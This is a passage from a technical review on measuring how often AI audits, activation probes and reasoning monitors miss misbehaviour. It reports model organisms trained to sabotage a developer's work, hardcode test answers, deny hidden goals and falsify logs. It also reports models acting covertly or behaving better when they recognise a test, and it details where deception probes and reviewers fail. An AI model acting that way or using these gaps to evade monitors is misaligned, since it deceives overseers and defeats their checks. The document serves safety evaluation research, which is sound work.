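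The agent sometimes failed even when it had the right evidence. For the model that hardcodes answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding.

An audit therefore works like a cascade, with the tool as the first step and the agent as the second. A developer who checks only whether the tool's output contains the answer will underestimate the miss rate, because the person or model grading that output knows what to look for and the agent doesn't.

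Natural-language descriptions of activations should help with the second step, because nobody has to interpret a list of features. On document-trained SFT models, activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools. The agent recognised the model with a bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, eight with sparse autoencoders and one with neither. The evidence across all 14 behaviours is weaker. The oracle beat chat alone on eight of them, but a tool that made no difference would do at least that well about 40% of the time, ignoring ties. Anthropic has since reported that agents using its own activation-to-text tool, which it also used on Claude Opus 4.6, found the root cause of one organism's behaviour without seeing its training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders or text access alone failed. Finding the root cause is a harder test than naming the behaviour, but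 this result covers only one organism.

### Models with nothing to find

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent knows that there is something to find. The experiment therefore can't measure a false alarm rate, and an auditor that reported every possible behaviour in every model would have a miss rate of zero. The agent also answers with a list of up to ten guesses, which gives it little opportunity to report that a model is fine, and a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses.

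Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. To make each of three saboteurs, they instructed this model to sabotage the company's work, collected its responses, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained the model on what remained. The two clean models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

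The researchers verified the model organisms' behaviour on tasks held out of training. All three saboteurs sometimes did something flagrantly destructive in Anthropic's work, and the benign models never did. Then Petri generated about 2,100 audit transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which model was which had two hours to study the results. He labelled all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

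On its own, the automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report omitted the other two saboteurs' incidents. Those two models' average scores were no higher than the benign models', because all five models behaved erratically in many transcripts and a few serious incidents had little effect on the average. The human auditor found these incidents by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

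That erratic behaviour also shows how much a false alarm rate depends on the choice of clean models. Both benign models looked worse than the production version of Sonnet 4.5. If Treutlein and colleagues had used benign models as well-behaved as the production version, the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur. Developers audit both well-behaved models and unfinished ones with various faults, and an audit's false alarm rate on the first kind does little to predict its rate on the second.

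Five models are too few to establish either rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would label all five correctly once in 32 tries. An auditor who misses 30% of saboteurs would still catch all three about a third of the time, and one with a 30% false alarm rate would clear both benign models about half the time. The result also applies only to overt sabotage, because the saboteurs did not try to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to detect, because each instance can look like an honest mistake.

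### Testing one suspicion at a time

AuditBench's agent starts without knowing which behaviour to look for, whereas the method that Kane and colleagues tested requires the auditor to suspect a particular one. The method briefly trains the model on examples of the suspected behaviour and uses how quickly the model learns it as evidence. A model that already has the hidden tendency should show the behaviour sooner than a model that lacks it.

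With ordinary training the difference is hard to see, because both models learn the behaviour. Kane and colleagues therefore let training change only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters that it would normally adjust. They compare the result with unrestricted training of the same model:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

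An $R$ near 1 means that the restricted training brought out nearly as much of the behaviour as full training would have. The auditor compares $R$ with its value for a control, which is either a similar model without the tendency or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour. If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, the difference between the model and the control disappears. Useful values of $p$ were usually between 3% and 25%.

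The first test used five small organisms that misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody reviews their answers. Each had a control trained on the same prompts but with only good answers. The researchers tried ten ways of exposing the organisms, with 100 responses each, but the organisms produced revealing responses no more often than the controls did. Restricted training at 5% distinguished all five organisms from their controls. It also distinguished unmodified Qwen3-14B from all seven AuditBench organisms that had passed the preregistered check. For these seven, the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour rather than examples of it. To test the organism with the bias against AI regulation, for instance, the researchers trained it on answers that dismissed internal safety reviews.

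The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to elicit from the model.

Seven out of seven can't be read as a detection rate of 100%, because the check had already removed the organisms whose behaviour was faint and the researchers knew which behaviour to test for. They also didn't fix in advance how large a difference should count as an alarm, so the method has no operating point yet. Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established its miss rate or false alarm rate. They suggest that it adds confidence to a set of audits because it works by a different mechanism, but they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic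 audit.

### Why 896 runs can be worth fewer than 30

AuditBench runs each tool configuration 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 runs. These runs aren't independent, because the 16 runs on one model repeat the same problem and the four models that share a behaviour are variations on one problem. With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the deference to users in 17 of 64. The agent's success on a fifteenth behaviour would depend largely on which of these it resembles, and more runs on the first 14 won't show which.

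A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the repetition costs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two runs on the same behaviour. With $N$ runs in groups of $m$, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is 896 and $m$ is 64, since each behaviour has four models with 16 runs each. Using one $\rho$ for all 64 runs is a simplification, because two runs on the same model probably agree more often than runs on two different models. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the 35.5% success rate, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the rate for behaviours in general.

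| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 896 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 123 | 4.3 points |
| 0.5 | 28 | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 14 | 12.8 points |

The AuditBench paper doesn't give the true $\rho$, but the contrast between 60 and 17 successes out of 64 suggests that it is well above zero. If it is 0.5, one run on each model gives as much information as about 22 independent runs. The other 15 runs per model raise that to 28, and further runs on the same models could not raise it any higher. Doubling the number of behaviours, with one run per model, would give 45. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the 14 behaviours as a random sample of everything a model might hide, when researchers picked them. A separate problem is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones.

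The repeated runs show how reliably the agent finds one particular behaviour in one particular model, and a difference between one success in 16 and 14 in 16 is far too large to be luck. The relevant sample depends on the claim. A claim about a new audit of the same model rests on the runs, a claim about a new behaviour rests on the 14 behaviours, and a claim about a new way of acquiring a behaviour rests on two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession.

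The same correlation limits what a developer gains by repeating an audit. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, an audit of 16 runs would miss the behaviour less than once in a thousand times. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two layers in parallel implies that a second run would miss 82% of the behaviours that the first run missed. Repetition helps with behaviours that the agent finds occasionally, but not with those it never finds. If the agent has a one in 16 chance of finding a behaviour on each run, 16 runs will find it at least once about 64% of the time. Sixteen runs can produce up to 160 guesses, most of them wrong, and someone who doesn't know the answer has to decide which ones to believe.

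## Measuring probes and reviewers that watch a running model

A probe or reviewer judges actions or transcripts, and one model can produce thousands of these, so researchers can test a runtime layer on far more cases than they can an audit. They have to set the alert threshold before they can measure the layer's miss rate.

### From an alert budget to a miss rate

Developers start with a set of planted cases, in which they know the model misbehaved because they arranged it, and a set of harmless cases, which should resemble the traffic that the layer will monitor. The layer scores every case. Developers then choose a false alarm rate they can tolerate, set the threshold so that this share of harmless cases triggers an alert, and count the planted cases that score below it.

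The highest false-alarm rate a monitor can run at depends on how many alerts staff have time to investigate. Suppose they can investigate 100 false alerts a week. If the model produces 10,000 harmless transcripts a week, the monitor can flag up to 1% of them. If it produces a million, the limit is 0.01%. Researchers often report miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would give staff on the larger system 10,000 false alerts a week unless another automated layer filtered them first.

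Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless cases. If ten of 1,000 harmless cases exceed the alert threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a true rate of 0.01%, the same 1,000 cases would probably produce no alerts.

*Control evaluations* also measure a miss rate, but a separate test team supplies the misbehaviour. The evaluators measure the share that goes undetected.

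### Why a high area under the curve isn't enough

Many papers summarise a layer's performance across all thresholds with one number, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The ROC curve plots a layer's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

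The curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, almost all of which are too high to be useful in practice. The range from 0 to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve (AUROC). If a layer catches nothing at false alarm rates below 2% and everything at higher rates, its AUROC is 0.98, but it misses all misbehaviour at a 1% false alarm rate.

The problem also arises with less extreme scores. If the scores of bad and harmless cases are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC determines the miss rate at each false alarm rate.

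| AUROC | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.98 | 28% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 42% |

Real probes can miss more than they would if their scores were normally distributed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, put them under pressure, and compared their reports to the user with records of what they had done. They also trained probes to recognise misleading reports. On runs by Gemini, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With normally distributed scores, it would have missed about 29% of the runs with false claims at a 1% false alarm rate, but it missed 81% (30 of 37). It missed 16 at a 2% false alarm rate and none at 5%.

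With only 37 bad cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 81% is wide, roughly 66% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold on single turns but counted catches over whole runs, which average 16 turns, so the false alarm rate per run is probably above 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model that processed the transcripts afterwards, rather than Gemini's own.

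The *partial area under the curve* leaves out the false alarm rates that a developer could never accept. Write $D(f)$ for the detection rate at false alarm rate $f$, and $\alpha$ for the highest acceptable rate. Dividing the partial area by $\alpha$ gives the average detection rate over the range:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} D(f)\,df$$

Joining AgentDecept's published points with straight lines gives an average of about 56% for $\alpha = 5\%$ and only 9% for $\alpha = 1\%$. The partial area is useful for comparing layers before a threshold is chosen. But it is an average, and the formulas for combining layers need each layer's miss rate at the threshold it will use.

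### Probes on lies they weren't trained on

A probe learns whatever separates the bad examples from the good ones in its training data, and something else may separate them in real use. Much of the research on this problem starts from a deception probe that Apollo Research published in 2025. As *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes, researchers combine instructions to be honest or deceptive with statements of fact, and train a classifier on the model's activations near the end of each statement. The probe scores an answer by averaging its output over the answer's tokens. Researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests, score above it.

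Apollo reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers, although the probe judges whole answers. When they set the threshold on whole answers, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%, a miss rate of about 27%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a detection rate of 86.7% in another reproduction on the role-playing dataset and describes this as matching Apollo's results.

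Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other data and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1 as the model. The middle columns of the table show results for a plain logistic regression on activations from two thirds of the way through the network, with a score threshold of 0.5.

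| What the model lied about | AUROC | Lies detected | AUROC of a probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

In the last two rows the AUROC is below 0.5, so the probe tends to give honest answers higher scores than lies. The 76% detection rate in the third row therefore doesn't show that the probe detects lies well. A layer with detection rate $d$ at false alarm rate $f$ has an AUROC of at least $d(1-f)$, so a probe with a 76% detection rate and an AUROC of 0.31 must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

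The probes in the last column were trained on half of each dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question about deception. Their high scores suggest that the activations contain the information needed to tell lies from honest answers, but that probes trained on other lies don't pick it up. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), matching the training data to the type of lie raised the area under the curve on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, though the average gain was only 0.108. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that the performance of probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles brought the average back to about 0.98, even on styles that weren't in the training data.

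A threshold can fail in a new setting even when the probe still ranks cases fairly well. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to deny a hidden behaviour, and kept only the denials that the model's own reasoning contradicted. Researchers disagree about what makes such a denial a lie. On these organisms, the Apollo probe's median AUROC was 0.75, down from 0.91 on lies that the base models were instructed to tell. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of honest answers it does not flag, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A probe that never raised an alert would score 0.50. If the false alarm rate was still 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means a miss rate of 95%.

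Larger and more varied training data has produced better results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false. They tested their probes on agents told to carry out a hidden side task, and counted every step from the start of that task as bad. In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best reviewer that read only the agents' actions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe could catch many more of the bad steps. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of them than a reviewer built on Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

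Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used in the test. Developers have to set it in advance on other data, so the false alarm rate in live use may not be 1%. The rates are also per step rather than per agent. Reviewers run through commercial services did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers blocked too many requests, and a blocked request leads to a miss however good the reviewer's judgement is.

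*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) presents a detector meant to avoid the transfer problem by using labelled data only to determine which end of its scale means lying. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for probes trained on one dataset and applied to others.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the activation probes that Google DeepMind has put into production on Gemini. These probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks, not for deception, but the paper is a useful example because it gives a separate error rate for each kind of traffic.

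Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, rather than fixing a false alarm rate. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. The table shows results on test data chosen to be of a different kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, read the same requests with a detection prompt.

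| Test data | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rates** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Miss rates** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
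| Attack requests in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that turn into attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attack requests rewritten by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. A very long prompt can reach about a million tokens, so a short harmful request hardly changes the average, and the probe misses 99% of such requests. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This cuts the miss rate to 3%, even though the training data included no long prompts.

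The overall weighted error on the test data was 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Flash. These figures are low mainly because most of the weight falls on ordinary requests, which rarely trigger either layer. They don't reveal that the chosen probe misses 42% of the attacks in the last row.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe and Flash in a cascade. Requests with very low probe scores pass, those with very high scores raise an alert directly, and Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either layer alone, but the error bars were wide. Flash doesn't review the requests with very high scores, so it can't correct any false alarms among them.

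### Scoring reviewers that read a model's reasoning

Reviewers that read reasoning need another kind of test, because they have to judge why a model gave an answer. In December 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of *monitorability*, which is how well a reviewer can work out what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six tests from that evaluation and divides them into three types. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, such as the theorems behind a physics answer. Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response. Intervention tests change the input and check whether the reviewer can identify the effect.

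In an intervention test, researchers ask a question with and without a cue, such as a hint that favours one answer. Some answers that match the cue would have matched it anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that researchers generally can't tell which ones these are, so they can't label each response and count the misses. OpenAI's metric compares rates instead, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out. Let $q_1$ be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and $q_0$ the share when it is absent. The cue is then responsible for at least this fraction of the matching answers:

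$$R = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}$$

If the reviewer attributes a share $z$ of the matching answers to the cue, the metric credits it with a detection rate of $z/R$, up to a maximum of 1. The full score also penalises false alarms:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1, \frac{z}{R}\right)\sqrt{T_0\,T_1}$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the shares of negative cases that the reviewer correctly leaves unflagged when the cue is absent and present, respectively. Suppose 60% of answers match the cue when it is present and 15% when it is absent, so $R$ is 0.75. If the reviewer flags 60% of the matching answers, its credited detection rate is 80%. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are both 0.9, the score is 0.72.

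The 80% figure is a best case. Out of 100 matching answers, the cue caused at least 75, and the reviewer flagged 60. If the cue caused exactly 75 and all 60 flags were on those answers, the reviewer caught 80% of them. If 25 of the flags were instead on answers that matched by coincidence, the reviewer caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%.

Reviewers with different detection and false alarm rates can also get the same monitorability score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the metric as sensitivity (the detection rate) times specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). A reviewer that catches 80% with 10% false alarms gets 0.72, and so does one that catches 90% with 20% false alarms. Neither would suit a developer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the score with no false alarm term,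 so a reviewer that flagged every answer would score a perfect 1.

Researchers can measure how much the reasoning helps reviewers by showing them different parts of the transcript. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tests reviewers on the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and all the messages. Reasoning matters most when the visible output shows no sign of misbehaviour. On the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues, a reviewer built on GPT-5.5 Pro that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while detectors based on activations or answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Part of that lead comes from the study's design, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. The reviewer also used a fixed threshold of eight out of ten, while the other detectors' thresholds were set for 1% false alarms.

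The length of the reasoning could also matter, since short reasoning gives a reviewer less to work with. But *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that training a model to reason more briefly doesn't always make it harder to monitor. Other changes in training may make monitoring harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic about training that accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning. A reviewer's score on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

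### Probes and readers on the same reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared a probe with text-based monitors on the same reasoning. They gave harmful requests to open-weight models and had each monitor predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse or comply. The text-based monitors included GPT-4.1, o4-mini, trained text classifiers and seven graduate students. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning.

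The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). On a 60-example test, the probe scored 62.1 and nothing else exceeded 57. On a full benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69.1 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1. Students who had seen labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

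Longer reasoning did not affect the probe's performance, and it continued to outperform the trained text classifiers as the reasoning grew from 500 to 4,000 tokens. The probe could also use the activations after 20 sentences of reasoning to predict a response that came up to 50 sentences later, which would give a developer time to stop the model before it answered.

These F1 scores can't be converted into a miss rate because Chan and colleagues treated refusals as the positive class. Recall here is the share of refusals that a monitor recognised, not the share of harmful answers it caught. The probe's lead also depends on the measure. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, a text classifier beat the probe by 53.2 to 52.7 on a second model and by 61.1 to 54.2 on a third. The language models in the comparison are also much older than the ones developers can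 now use as reviewers.

### What to record

In the Gemini results, the chosen probe and Flash each miss 8.58% of short attack requests, but the published rates don't show how many requests get past both. Measuring that requires a record of each layer's verdict on each request. Developers should keep the scores as well as the verdicts so they can work out what each layer would have done at another threshold. They should also label requests that a provider blocked, so that a missing answer from the reviewer isn't counted as a verdict of harmless.

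The record should describe how the developers set the threshold, including the harmless cases they used and the unit of the false alarm rate. At a nominal 1% false alarm rate, Apollo's probe had a miss rate of either 4% or 27%, depending on whether the calibration used tokens or answers.

It should also identify which version of the model the layer monitored, because retraining changes the activations that a probe reads and the reasoning that a reviewer reads. The reviewer's own model version and prompt matter too. The monitored model's instructions can also change the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not believe it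 has the goal when it talks to free users, in which case those denials aren't lies and the probe was right not to flag them.

Finally, each case needs a category of misbehaviour, and each category needs its own count. Percentages alone would hide how few cases some categories contain, since 30 misses out of 37 and 810 out of 1,000 are both 81%.

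## Whether planted cases stand in for real misbehaviour

A miss rate measured on planted cases holds for real misbehaviour only if both are about equally hard for the layers to catch. The difficulty may differ because a planted case isn't a true example of the behaviour researchers wanted, because planting leaves traces that a layer can detect, or because the model recognises the test. Real misbehaviour may also fall mostly in the categories where the layers are weakest.

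### Labels that depend on intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't confidently label enough examples as deceptive or honest to test a deception detector. The paper is about *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to give an opponent a false belief. To tell a bluff from a reflex, an observer has to know what the deceiver believes and wants, and with language models both are uncertain.

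One of Smith and colleagues' cases is a model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may only have given it a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think finding out would take a separate investigation.

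Roleplay causes a similar problem. Models are usually reluctant to lie, so researchers often put them in a story that calls for lying. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model was playing a part, it wasn't trying to deceive the user, so a detector that doesn't flag this answer may be right.

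A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count it as lying when it contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But a model playing a MASK character almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop roleplaying. If the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

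Bad labels can distort a miss rate in either direction. Suppose that 100 cases labelled as deception are really 60 roleplays and 40 deceptions.

| | Roleplays caught | Deceptions caught | Measured miss rate | Miss rate on deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 95% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| Layer B | 20% | 90% | 52% | 10% |

A developer who trusted the labels would choose layer A, which is five times as likely to miss a real deception.

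Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient alone. The first is to look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.

The second is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is almost certainly correct, and Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But if a model deceives the user without writing down its intention, the method labels the response as honest. A layer that only detects written intentions could then have a miss rate of zero on the test set and still miss every deception of this kind in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's test on organisms that deny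 a hidden behaviour has this limitation.

The third option is to finetune a belief or a habit of lying into a model. Researchers would still need to check what the model believes, which is harder if training has also taught it to conceal the belief. A fourth option is to study agents at work, where a model's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this, but real behaviour has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. Lastly, detectors developed on simple deception may generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception, which are missing.

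This argument is strongest against layers meant to detect intent. If the bad case is an act, such as deleting a log or opening a forbidden network connection, a record can show whether it happened. Developers can therefore measure a miss rate for such acts without determining what the model believed. They still have to ask whether a probe or a reviewer responds the same way to an act the model was instructed to perform as to one it chose.

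### Traces of planting

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by *narrow finetuning*, which is further training on data about one topic or habit. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted this difference into words, and also added it to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated requests. For a model with planted false beliefs about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the difference made the model answer a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

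An agent built on GPT-5 that received these results and could give the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, although it could use 50 prompts. The standard for success was low (for the organisms with false beliefs, naming the topic was enough), but the gap was just as clear at a higher standard. The agent with the results scored at least four out of five for 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

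These traces seem to come from narrow training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or none. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed this constant component from three small models, all three got worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above two. However, one small Llama model also learned the planted beliefs less well when unrelated text was added.

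An audit that used this comparison would miss only 9% of the organisms, but it could miss a far larger share of models that had acquired a bad disposition through broad training. The bias doesn't affect every audit equally. For example, AuditBench's tools can't exploit the trace in this way because they don't compare a model with its earlier version.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Researchers train many model organisms to deny what they do, and a model that became misaligned by accident may not have had this training. Whether planting makes detection easier or harder overall therefore depends on how the behaviour is planted. Developers can roughly gauge the effect by planting the same behaviour in several ways and comparing the miss rates. If the rates differ widely, as they do between AuditBench's two planting methods, there is little reason to apply either rate to a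 behaviour that nobody planted. A direct test would need naturally misaligned models whose dispositions researchers already know.

### Models that recognise tests

Realistic behaviour and a correct label don't help if the model acts differently because it suspects a test. Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were tests. The areas under the ROC curve ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models the newest version did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't show how often a model raises the question by itself, or whether it acts on the answer.

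OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has evidence that some models do act on it. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. In test environments unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. In conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

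The two measurements used different methods, so recognition of tests isn't the only possible reason for the gap. In a more direct experiment, researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Training against covert actions also made the remarks more common, so part of the improvement in test results may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

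Training unrelated to safety can have the same effect. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during training to make it more capable, which included no alignment tests.

Other models seem to be affected less, or in a different direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that refused a harmful task but complied once researchers altered its activations to *increase* its awareness of being tested. A model may well treat a harmful action in a simulation as harmless. In another of the paper's examples, decreasing the awareness turned a refusal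 into compliance. Developers therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed amount to every miss rate.

Researchers also can't find the cases where a model suspects a test just by searching its reasoning for phrases like "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In each, a probe at the best network layer could distinguish test prompts from real conversations with an area under the curve above 0.7. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign that it thought it was being tested. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. The probe may partly respond to differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so its results don't prove that the models silently believed they were being tested, but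 the low rate of such remarks doesn't prove that suspicion is rare either.

One of OpenAI's environments tests whether a model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about oversight or reward in this environment fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

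All of this concerns how often a model misbehaves. In a behavioural audit, that also affects the miss rate, which is how often a layer fails to detect a problem. If a model with a bad disposition recognises the audit and behaves well throughout, the audit misses it.

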